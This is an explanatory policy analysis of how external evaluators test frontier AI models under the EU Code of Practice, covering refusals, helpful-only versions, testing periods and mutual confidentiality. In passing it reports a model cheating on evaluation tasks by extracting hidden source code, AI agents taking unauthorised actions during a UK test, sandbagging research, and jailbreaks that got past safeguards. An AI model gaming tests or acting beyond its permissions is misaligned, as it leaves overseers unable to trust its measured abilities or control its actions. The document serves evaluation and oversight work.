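### How refusals distort a score

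Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it can solve at least 30% of a set of 200 hacking tasks. Its new model could solve 80 of them (40%) if it attempted them all, but it refuses half of the set. If it refuses easy and hard tasks alike, it solves 40 of the 100 tasks it attempts. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures records a score of 20%, which is below the threshold even though the model's actual capability is above it.

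The evaluator can try to correct for this afterwards:

| How the evaluator treats the 100 refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| As failures | 40 of 200, or 20% |
| Leaves them out | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| As successes | 140 of 200, or 70% |

Excluding refused tasks from the score gives the right answer only if the model refuses easy and hard tasks alike. Suppose a model could solve 80 of 200 tasks, but it refuses 100 of the 200, including 60 it could solve. It then solves only 20 of the 100 tasks it attempts. Its score is 10% if refusals count as failures and 20% if they are excluded, so even the corrected score understates the danger from a model that could solve 40% of the tasks.

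Counting refusals as successes never underestimates the model, but a model that refused every task would score 100%. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, gives both the original score and this upper limit for a test of practical biology knowledge. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of a threshold, as 20% and 70% do here, the test doesn't show whether the model has reached it.

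High refusal rates occur in practice. The nonprofit SecureBio (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with other models on questions about dangerous human pathogens. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Because it answered so few, and those may be unusual, its performance on them is weak evidence of how it would have done on the rest.

A model can also refuse a task and still complete much of it. On one protein-design task, GPT-5.5 began every run with a refusal but still earned points because it then suggested an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. An evaluator who excluded all refusals would have missed this evidence of ability.

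Filters cause a similar problem that can be harder to notice. *FUSE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports that the share of empty responses ranged from zero to 78.6% across twelve models, and attributes this to silent filtering by providers. Such filters can improve a product's safety score without making the model less capable. Evaluators should therefore report empty responses separately from explicit refusals.

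### What evaluators should receive before and after release

Under Appendix 3.4, signatories commit to giving external evaluators access before release, including, as appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations. They also promise engineering support to find and fix refusals that could cause evaluators to underestimate the model's abilities.

After release, Measure 3.5 gives external evaluators free access to three things, as set out in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces:

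1. the most capable version on the market with regard to the risk
2. that version's chains-of-thought, if available
3. the matching version with the fewest safety mitigations for that risk, with its chains-of-thought as available

The most capable version can differ from one risk to another. For example, a version with coding tools may be the most capable for cyberattacks, while another is better at persuasion. The version with the fewest safety mitigations must correspond to the most capable version, so a helpful-only version of last year's model would not qualify.

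"If available" is less clear, because many companies hide the raw chain-of-thought from customers. The better reading is that hidden reasoning is available if the provider can supply it. A provider might argue otherwise, but then the second item would give evaluators nothing that an ordinary customer lacks.

Companies now sometimes sell one model in several configurations, which makes it harder to identify which version to provide. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, with additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It also released the same model to a small number of trusted partners under the name Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. If any of those partners received Mythos 5 commercially in the EU, it was probably the most capable version on the market in those risk areas.

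Even a configuration like Mythos may not have the fewest safety mitigations. Anthropic reports that Mythos's successor, Mythos 5.1, still refused malicious coding requests at rates comparable to other recent Claude models. The company used a separate helpful-only version to test how well the model could run an influence campaign. An external evaluator assessing harmful manipulation could therefore ask for that version.

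### If no helpful-only version exists

Appendix 3.4 and Measure 3.5 both give a helpful-only version, "if it exists", as an example. The qualifier applies only to the example. A company that never trained a helpful-only version still has some version with fewer mitigations than its finished product, and it should offer that version.

The company has several ways to reduce the mitigations:

- **Switch off the filters.** This requires no training, but the model will still refuse many requests.
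- **Remove safety instructions from the system prompt.** Anthropic found that such instructions improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, so leaving them in can affect the results.
- **Share an earlier checkpoint.** A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. One from before refusal training may answer more freely, but it may also be worse at following instructions or using tools.
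- **Train the refusals away.** The company, or an evaluator with fine-tuning access, trains the model on examples in which it complies with harmful requests.

Some mitigations are much harder to remove. If a company filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, even a helpful-only version will lack that knowledge. The evaluator usually doesn't need the company to train a new model without the filter, because someone trying to misuse the model couldn't do that either. But if customers can fine-tune the model, the evaluator should test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

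The Code does not expressly require a company to create a helpful-only version, but other commitments come close to requiring one before release. Tests must match what relevant misusers could do, so they have to account for any who could remove refusals by fine-tuning. Measure 7.3 also requires the Model Report to compare the risks with mitigations in place against those of the "fully elicited" model. A company that has only switched off its filters will struggle to make that comparison if the model still refuses half the tasks.

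Evaluators have a weaker argument after release, because Appendix 3 governs the full risk assessment and not the free access under Measure 3.5. A company with no helpful-only version could offer only the model without filters. But a company that did its pre-release assessment properly will often have made a version with few refusals, which it must then share with the evaluators it selects.

### Why evaluators also need the finished version

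A helpful-only version shows what someone could do with the model if every refusal and filter failed, but not how likely those safeguards are to fail. Appendix 3.3 therefore also commits signatories to testing their safety mitigations, including against people who try to break them. The more the case for release depends on a mitigation, the more thoroughly signatories must test it.

Results from the helpful-only version help determine how much safeguard testing is necessary. If that version cannot carry out a dangerous task even with skilled help, the company does not need filters to prevent that task. If it can, the case for release depends on the safeguards, and the evaluator needs the finished product to test them.

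Tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show why evaluators need access to more than one version. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers both the launch candidate and a "railfree" (helpful-only) version. One task was to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. The launch candidate refused, while the railfree version set a new record and reliably evaded one commercial screening system, though by a method that would be inconvenient in practice.

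SecureBio needed the railfree version to learn that the model could do the task, and the launch candidate to learn that it refused to. Neither result shows how well the refusal would withstand a determined attacker. SecureBio also tested the model's biology safeguards after its limited release and found that it refused 66% of high-risk prompts, whereas the best models refuse over 90%.

Evaluators can also use the two versions together. When OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to GPT-5.5, CAISI's cybersecurity experts worked mainly with the launch version and switched to a version with reduced refusals when the launch version refused a request. This kept the testing close to what a real user would experience and let it continue after a refusal.

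Refusals may not be the only reason the two versions score differently, because the training that removes refusals can also change other abilities. The evaluator can check this by giving both versions harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If they do equally well, refusals are the most likely explanation for a gap on the dangerous tasks.

### When the tested version is not the released one

A company will probably understate what its model can do if it presents results from the finished product as a measure of capability. It will overstate the danger of the product if it presents results from a helpful-only version as a measure of what the public can get.

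Testing a model with its filters off but its refusal training intact may not measure either its abilities or the accuracy of its refusals after release well. SecureBio received GPT-5.5 in this form, and the refusals left too little data for firm conclusions about some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 also refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 had its filters on, so SecureBio could not clearly conclude how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse once released.

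This version can still be useful for testing one layer of protection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around refusals, ran without the safeguards in the finished product, so the results apply only to one layer. When experts tested GPT-5.5's biology safeguards, they got past the model's own refusals, but OpenAI says the final set of safeguards blocked the serious cases they found. The first result alone would have made the product seem less safe than it was.

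Early checkpoints create a different problem, because further training can change both a model's abilities and what it refuses to do. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a testing period of 20 business days that the tested version no longer represents the released one. A worrying result from an early checkpoint is still a useful warning, but a reassuring one is weaker evidence because the model may have become more capable afterwards.

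SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released model, and it planned to repeat its tests on the final version. Repeating even a few tests can show whether the earlier results still hold. If they don't, the evaluator should repeat the rest or limit its conclusions to the checkpoint it tested.

Safeguards can also change late. In six hours of expert work, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not confirm that the final ones fixed the problem because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration error.

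Even a test of the finished product can go out of date. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can adjust the model's filters at any time, so any score measured with the filters on describes "a moving target".

An evaluation report should therefore give the following details for every result:

- the exact checkpoint, and whether it is the one that the company released
- which filters were on
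- whether the model had refusal training
- the system prompt and tools
- the date of the test

OpenAI (2026) followed part of this practice when it published cybersecurity results for GPT-6 Astra. It noted that the results reflected a special form of access, "not the default production configuration", so readers know that an ordinary customer might not get the same performance.

### Which companies have shared such versions

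Companies have shared these versions unevenly. The 2025 cases below come from a Future of Life Institute comparison that relies partly on the companies' own survey answers. For most companies, the comparison records the deepest access any outsider received, so other evaluators may have received less. The 2026 cases come from OpenAI, SecureBio, METR (2026) and Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

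| Company and model | External evaluator | Risk area | Version shared before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | At least one of nine named organisations | Several, including biology and cyberattacks | Helpful-only or base model, without filters |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Not named | Autonomous systems, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and societal risk | Filters off, but no helpful-only version |
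| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Not named | Not stated | Helpful-only or base model, without filters |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 (2025) | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | "General safety issues" | Helpful-only or base model, without filters |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | Early snapshots, with no mention of fewer mitigations |
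| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (2026) | CAISI | Biology and cyberattacks | Launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (2026) | UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattacks | Launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (2026) | SecureBio | Biology | Two earlier checkpoints with filters off |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | METR | Automated AI research and loss of control | Final checkpoint and a railfree version |
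| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | SecureBio | Biology | Launch candidate and a railfree version |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | None |

The Future of Life Institute found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

To test GPT-5.5 for biological risk, OpenAI gave CAISI a checkpoint with reduced refusals but gave SecureBio a model that still refused. The system card doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI may have trusted CAISI more because it is a government body, or it may have had practical reasons. Once a company has made a reduced-refusal version for one evaluator, it can no longer truthfully tell another that no such version exists.

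Anthropic's decision not to give Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before release does not in itself break the Code, since signatories choose their own evaluators. Compliance depends on whether other qualified evaluators tested the model for each of the four risks, or whether an exemption applied.

Even with fewer safety mitigations, a model's capabilities can be difficult to measure. METR had a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol but could not reliably estimate the length of software tasks, in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, but over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

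### The risk that evaluators misuse these versions

Providers have good reason to be careful with a model that will help with almost anything. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack. An honest evaluator could also leak dangerous outputs or lose control of an account. The paper suggests precautions such as temporary accounts and records of what evaluators do.

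Measure 3.5 of the Code allows for this concern by letting the number of evaluators, the selection criteria and the security measures differ for each of the three kinds of post-release access. A company could give many researchers the finished model, fewer of them its chain-of-thought, and only a small, carefully vetted group the version with the fewest mitigations.

A company can also limit the danger by removing refusals for only one risk. An evaluator studying cyberattacks doesn't need a model that will also help make a biological weapon. The wording of Measure 3.5 supports this approach because it refers to the fewest mitigations "with regard to the systemic risk" in question.

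Companies would find it harder to justify withholding the least restricted version from all evaluators. Anthropic already offers some trusted partners a configuration with fewer safeguards, and OpenAI gives vetted security professionals access to less restricted cyber capabilities. If these companies can vet customers, they can probably vet evaluators too. Measure 3.5 lets them give the riskiest version to fewer evaluators, but the number must still be "adequate", so they are unlikely to be allowed to choose none.

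## Setting the testing period

External evaluators need time to test a model, as well as the right version of it and deep enough access. Signatories of the Code promise them that time, but not a fixed number of days.

### What "at least 20 business days" means

Under Appendix 3.4, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, evaluation teams, including external ones, get the time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. The right amount depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. In the appendix's example, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods.

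Signatories have promised enough time for competent work, so a company can break the promise by allowing 20 working days for a study that needs 40, or keep it by allowing 12 for a test that needs ten. The 20-day figure is still more than a casual example. In the Code, "appropriate" includes "necessary", so by its own standard most evaluations need at least 20 working days. A company that offers less should be able to explain what makes its evaluation unusual.

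Charnock and colleagues treat the 20 days as a requirement for most evaluations and include them in even the lowest of their three access levels. This goes slightly beyond the Code's wording but makes no difference in ordinary cases. AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, is worded more cautiously than the Code. It describes 20 business days as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems, as quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

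The Code also leaves open when the period starts and ends. METR received its first checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. By miclchen's dates, METR received the model 20 weekdays before release but shared its preliminary results within 17. A contract should therefore state when access begins, when it ends and when the results are due. An evaluator that loses access before finishing its analysis cannot go back to the model to check a surprising result.

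### When fewer or more days make sense

An evaluator can work faster if it tested the previous model with the same tasks and software, because it has little left to design and fewer bugs to find. A narrow question also takes less time than a broad one. If a dangerous ability shows up on the second day, the evaluator doesn't need 18 more days to establish that the model has it, but it may need them to measure how reliably the model uses it.

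The appendix mentions novelty because new methods take longer. In a human uplift study, researchers have to get ethical approval, recruit participants and give them time to attempt the task. Work on a model's internals is also slow. Charnock and colleagues suggest more than 20 business days for these white-box methods, because evaluators have more to try and more documents to study. In the sandbagging experiment described earlier, the blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models and still ran out of time.

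Deeper access can make up for some lost time, because output probabilities reduce the sampling an evaluator needs to do and detailed internal results help it interpret its own findings faster. But Charnock and colleagues warn that different kinds of access do not replace one another. A company that offers output probabilities can fairly argue for a shorter test of rare answers, but not for a shorter test of whether the model can complete a week-long hacking project.

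### Compute, staff and engineering support

An evaluator who can run only a few tests at a time can do little in twenty days. Point 4 of Appendix 3.4 therefore also provides for adequate compute for long, parallel and repeated runs, adequate staffing, and engineering support to find bugs that lower a model's scores.

Suppose an evaluator gives the model ten attempts at each of 50 hacking tasks, and every attempt takes four hours. That makes 2,000 hours of running time. If the evaluator can run 20 attempts at once, the full set takes 100 hours, or a little over four days around the clock.

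Now suppose the evaluator has two weeks. It starts the run at 9 am on the first Monday and has the results at 1 pm on Friday. That afternoon it discovers that a software tool failed during many attempts, so the scores are too low. It fixes the bug and starts again at 5 pm. The second run finishes at 9 pm on Tuesday, which leaves three working days to read 500 transcripts and write the report. Even if a team of three did nothing but read, it would have less than nine minutes per transcript. This schedule works only if the evaluator had everything ready when access began.

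The number of simultaneous attempts makes a large difference:

| Attempts at once | One full run | With one rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 hours (about 17 days) | 800 hours (about 33 days) |
| 20 | 100 hours (about 4 days) | 200 hours (about 8 days) |
| 100 | 20 hours | 40 hours |

With five attempts running at once, even 20 business days, or about 25 calendar days from the first morning to the last evening, would be too short for a single rerun. Testing a helpful-only version as well as the finished product would double every figure in the table.

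The evaluator could save time by making fewer attempts at each task, but it would miss more of what the model can do. If a model solves a task one time in five, the chance that every attempt fails is 11% with ten attempts and 64% with two. The Code's standard of scientific rigour supports more attempts, since its examples of good practice include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions and detailed inspection of transcripts.

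Developers commonly limit how much external evaluators can use their models. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security*, a November 2025 comparison of eight developers, records that Google and xAI gave external evaluators higher quotas than business customers but still capped their requests. Google set each cap according to the evaluator's needs. Z.ai reported no limits. An evaluator can estimate the quota it needs by multiplying tasks, attempts and hours, allowing for at least one rerun, and dividing by the hours available. It should have that figure written into the contract before testing starts.

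The Code lets a company rely on the external evaluator's assurance that it has enough staff. An evaluator that gives this assurance too readily will find it hard to blame the company later for an inadequate evaluation. A longer testing period helps only if the evaluator's staff are free to use it, and good evaluators are in demand. METR, for example, published its summaries on Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 1 and 22 September 2026, and its observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 are dated 23 September.

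Engineering support can save days at the start of testing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, the software that lets the model use tools and work on code. Support is just as useful at the end if something goes wrong. An on-call engineer might have fixed the configuration error that kept the UK AI Security Institute from checking OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5.

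The testing period needs to include time for analysis. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure because it cheated. When METR excluded the attempts in which the model cheated, it estimated that the model could manage tasks of up to 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because several of the longest tasks had no data left. METR thinks that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. To test this, an evaluator would have to reword the tasks and run them again, and few schedules include time for that.

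### Counting back from the release date

A company that starts without an evaluator needs far more than 20 days. In this calendar, the lengths of the public call and the testing period are the Code's own examples, and the other two figures are assumptions:

| Step | Business days | Starts before release |
|---|---|---|
| Public call for evaluators | 20 | 11 weeks |
| Contracts and vetting | 10 | 7 weeks |
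| Testing | 20 | 5 weeks |
| The company's decision | 5 | 1 week |
| **Total** | **55** | |

To release a model in mid-June, the company would have to publish its call for evaluators at the end of March. If it publishes the call much later, it will also struggle to rely on the exemption for a failed search.

With a standing contract, the company has already done the first two steps, so only 25 business days (five weeks) remain. The evaluator can also prepare its tests on the previous model and spend more of its 20 days running them.

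The five days for the decision are easy to cut short, but the purpose of testing before release is to inform that decision. If the evaluator reports a worrying result the evening before launch, the company must either ignore it or postpone the release at the last minute. If the company concludes that the risk is unacceptable, it also needs time to add safeguards and reassess the risk, and five days may not be enough.

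### How long evaluators have had in practice

Companies have often allowed much less time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Anthropic called this "fairly short notice", according to miclchen.

Other companies reported longer periods that year. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, the longest continuous access that any external evaluator had before release was two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, three to five weeks for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok 4. It gives no length for the other five developers. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no leading company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days. The xAI figure, equivalent to at least 25 business days, contradicts this. But it comes from the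 company's own survey answer, and xAI did not name the evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them to confirm it.

Some of the best information for 2026 comes from the evaluators. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with the model's reasoning visible. METR (2026) also reports ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5, during which it used five tasks. METR's (2026) summary of Claude Mythos 5 doesn't give a testing period. METR (2026) dates its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the release date as 9 November.

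The figures for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in the table come from miclchen, who collected them from the companies' system cards with an AI model's help and spot-checked them, so they are less certain than METR's own statements.

| Model and month of release (2026) | External evaluator | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | CAISI | One week |
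| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Apollo Research | Not disclosed; first checkpoint 12 days before launch |
| GPT-5.5, April | SecureBio | 8 days, from 2 to 9 April |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | METR | Not disclosed in METR's summary |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | METR | Not disclosed in METR's summary |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | UK AI Security Institute | No access before release |
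| Claude Opus 5.5, September | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November | METR | Observations on an early version, 47 days before release |

All of the stated testing periods are shorter than 20 business days. The two longest are 10 business days, and both date from after enforcement began in August 2026. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute but gave similar US organisations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

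The table does not prove that any company broke its promises. METR examined whether the models could automate AI research, which is only part of the risk of losing control. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says that the company engages external evaluators under its compliance framework for the Code. Some of those evaluators may have had longer than METR. A company could also argue that ten days were enough for METR's approach, which relied mainly on information from Anthropic. But if 20 days is appropriate for most evaluations, periods half that long should be unusual, and so far they look more like the norm.

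Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accommodated a longer assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March, or about 20 business days. The assessment was not tied to a release, which probably made it easier to find the time.

### Whether long testing periods delay releases

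Companies can reasonably object to longer testing because, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, it takes more staff time and may delay a release. Release schedules have also become very tight. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks in autumn 2026, while the calendar above would take 11 weeks for a single model.

A standing contract solves much of this problem by saving six weeks. METR says it worked on all three of those models under an unpaid agreement for AI R&D assessment, so it probably did not have to negotiate from scratch each time. Evaluators with continuous access inside a company can avoid most of the time pressure.

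Companies can also plan further ahead than the objection implies. Signatories already have to estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher risk level than their existing ones. In the Model Report, they describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months. A company that can make these forecasts can usually reserve an evaluator's time, even if the exact release date changes.

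Testing can start on an earlier checkpoint while the company is still training the model. METR made its observations on Mythos 5.2 almost seven weeks before the model came out, so its work probably did not delay the release. The company can reuse any results that still hold for the final version, but someone has to check which ones do.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies reduce the burden on staff by appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation and by using common standards, so that they spend less time negotiating terms. Much of the work, such as setting up accounts and explaining the company's tools, is the same whether the evaluator stays for one week or four.

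Finally, the company can postpone some of the paperwork. Signatories normally give the AI Office the full Model Report by the time they release the model. Under Measure 7.7, they may deliver it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they provide an interim report without delay. The interim report has to include:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
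- the conditions under which this justification would no longer hold
- how the company decided to proceed, including whether and how external evaluators' input informed the decision
- any information showing that the model materially changes the wider risk landscape

The company can add the full list of test results, sample transcripts and descriptions of each method to the report after the launch. If these would take two weeks to write up, it can give the evaluators two more weeks to test.

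The company cannot postpone the testing itself in this way, because the Code requires a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. An evaluation that finishes during the 15 days is too late to inform the release decision.

These measures will not remove every delay, because the final version of a model may exist only shortly before the planned launch. But with a contract in place and most of the work done on earlier checkpoints, the remaining delay should be days, not months. The Code also gives companies little room to shorten the tests for commercial reasons, so a company that has promised its customers a launch date must still give its evaluators enough time.

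### When the model changes during testing

A change to the model can undo finished work, but it rarely undoes all of it. What the evaluator has to repeat depends on the change:

- **A new filter.** Results from a version without filters remain valid as a measure of capability. The evaluator has to repeat its tests of the safeguards.
- **Further training.** The evaluator should check both abilities and refusals again.
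- **New tools or more computing power per answer.** Earlier scores may now be too low, especially on long tasks that the model almost completed.

The evaluator can start by repeating a sample of the tasks. In the 50-task example, repeating ten tasks takes 20 hours with 20 attempts running at once. The most informative tasks to repeat are those the earlier version narrowly failed and those that decide whether the model crosses a risk threshold. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the evaluator needs another 100 hours for the full set. If the last planned test is scheduled for the last day of access, there is no time for these repeat tests.

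The contract can deal with late changes by setting a date after which the company will not alter the model, except to repair a serious fault. If the company does alter it, the evaluator gets the extra days it needs to repeat the affected tests. The evaluator should also get extra days if the company suspends access. Ticong reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after AI agents took unauthorised actions during a UK test that mainly involved Mythos 5. There may be good reasons for such a pause, but a five-day pause leaves an evaluator with only 15 of its 20 days.

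A company cannot avoid the problem by releasing an older version and upgrading it a week later. If a deliberate change undermines its case that the model is safe, the company must complete a new full assessment before it puts the changed version on the market. Measure 7.6 lists further training, additional tools and more computing power as examples of changes that can have this effect. The company may then also need another external evaluation.

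### How a short testing period affects the report

Sometimes the evaluator declines to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo provided no formal assessment because it expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the necessary experiments. A reader who saw only Apollo's name in a list of external testers could easily assume that it had found the model safe.

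More often, the evaluator reaches a weak conclusion. METR tested Mythos 5 on a minimal set of tasks meant to quickly establish the limit of its abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to show that limit, and METR had no harder ones ready. METR still judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident. METR did not say how long it had, so it is unclear how much another two weeks would have helped.

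An evaluator with little time may also rely on what the company tells it. For Mythos 5.1, METR's main evidence included Anthropic's scores for the model on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR supplemented this evidence with three tests of its own. This approach was probably a sensible use of ten days, and METR described the assessment as preliminary. But if Anthropic's benchmark scores were wrong, those tests might not have revealed it.

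Rushed testing is harder to spot when the report is less candid. An evaluator in a hurry will tend to use existing tests, make few attempts at each task and leave odd results unexplained. It may then report a single score without a margin of error, or describe the model's failures without checking whether a bug caused them. A careless evaluator can do the same with two months, so these signs don't prove that time was short, but the dates of access usually settle the question. Signatories must describe in the Model Report what access and resources they gave external evaluators, or have the evaluators tell the AI Office directly, so the AI Office can ask for the dates if they are missing. Other readers depend on the evaluator to publish when it received the model, when it lost access and which version it had on the last day.

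## Security checks and confidentiality on both sides

In an external evaluation, the provider wants to protect the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, from thieves and competitors. The evaluator wants its tests to stay secret from the provider, which could train the model on them.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes this conflict with sets. Each side has a private set *P* of things it wants to hide and a required set *R* of things it needs to learn from the other. If the evaluator needs activations that the provider wants to hide, the provider's *P* overlaps with the evaluator's *R*, which creates a privacy problem. If the provider also needs to see inputs that the evaluator wants to hide, the evaluator's *P* overlaps with the provider's *R*, and the problem is mutual.

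The paper argues that existing arrangements protect providers far better than evaluators. When it was published, all external evaluations were voluntary, so a company that disliked an evaluator's terms could decline the evaluation. It also warns that a badly designed legal requirement could reverse the imbalance and put models at risk. The Code places duties on both providers and evaluators.

### What the evaluator owes

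Appendix 3.5 of the Code, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, requires evaluators to have suitable security protocols and, if they need access to commercially confidential information, to agree to protect it. An evaluator that doesn't need such information can therefore qualify without a confidentiality agreement. Most pre-release evaluators will still sign one, because the existence of an unreleased model is often confidential.

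The Code doesn't specify the protocols. The fullest public list comes from a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, with support from Google. They identify seven security risks:

- theft of the model
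- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the company built it
- manipulation of the model, for example by planting a hidden trigger
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
- stolen credentials
- access that stays open after the evaluation ends

The report rates each risk for several kinds of access. It also rates weaponisation (using the model to cause real harm), which it treats as an outcome of the other risks.

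| What the evaluator can reach | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Model outputs | Bypassing of safeguards |
| Model internals, read only | Theft, accidental exposure |
| Model internals, with the ability to change them | Manipulation, bypassing of safeguards, weaponisation, lingering access |
| Training data | Reconstruction of capabilities, accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
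| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, lingering access |

The paper calls these ratings indicative, and most of its examples come from outside external evaluation. The closest example is LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved researchers in February 2023. The model's full parameters then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a good argument against sending out copies, but it has little bearing on evaluators who work through an API and never hold a copy.

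The recommended controls are mostly ordinary cybersecurity measures: hardware security keys, safe storage of transcripts, credentials that expire automatically and a checklist for closing accounts. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, but their table of controls has no entry for it. The nearest item is fine-tuning in a sandbox, an isolated environment. An evaluator that wants to fine-tune should probably propose a sandbox itself, along with a promise that no customer will ever use the altered copy.

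### Who needs a background check

Appendix 4.4, point 1, calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased model parameters. It also covers people who could reach the systems that manage such access. Appendix 3.5 provides for adequate access for evaluators "without prejudice to" this point, so an evaluator cannot rely on Appendix 3.5 to avoid a check.

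"Unreleased" here refers to the model's parameters, so the checks can still apply after a chatbot goes on sale. They stop applying once the company publishes the parameters for download. The whole security commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

An evaluator who only sends prompts through an API cannot normally reach the model's parameters and shouldn't need a check under this point. An evaluator who works on the company's internal systems probably needs one. Fine-tuning through an API is harder to classify because it changes the parameters of a copy, which looks like write access, but the evaluator never sees or handles them. The checks are meant to stop insiders from stealing the model, so there is little reason to require them for evaluators who use a well-isolated fine-tuning service.

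The Code does not specify who carries out the check, what would disqualify someone or how long it may take. A provider could use that freedom to exclude a known critic or to delay the check until the testing period ends. The two sides can avoid this by agreeing on written criteria and a deadline, and having a neutral firm do the vetting. Measure 6.2 also lets signatories replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective. If a specialist's check is late, that person could work in supervised sessions in the meantime.

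### What the provider owes

Before release, signatory providers promise not to undermine an evaluation by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" without the evaluator's express permission. After release, Measure 3.5 lets them access, store and analyse evaluation results, but only to assess and mitigate systemic risk from the model. They need express permission to train on the inputs or outputs.

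The earlier rule is stricter, but it does not limit what a provider may do with the data once the evaluator has given permission. A provider that gets permission to store transcripts "for debugging" might later argue that it can also study them for other reasons. Permission should therefore state the purpose, who may see the data and when it will be deleted.

The ban on training after release has no exception for safety training. If an evaluator finds 30 prompts that get past the model's refusals, the provider may study them to fix the weakness, but it needs permission to train the model on them. Most evaluators will want to give permission, and they can release those 30 prompts while withholding the rest of the test set.

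### Why a leaked test loses its value

Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and the provider has seen a random 50 of the 100. About 20 of the solvable tasks are in each half. If the provider trains the model on the answers to the 50 leaked tasks, the score rises to about 70. If it trains the model to refuse those 50, the score falls to about 20. In either case, the model's ability on other tasks may hardly have changed.

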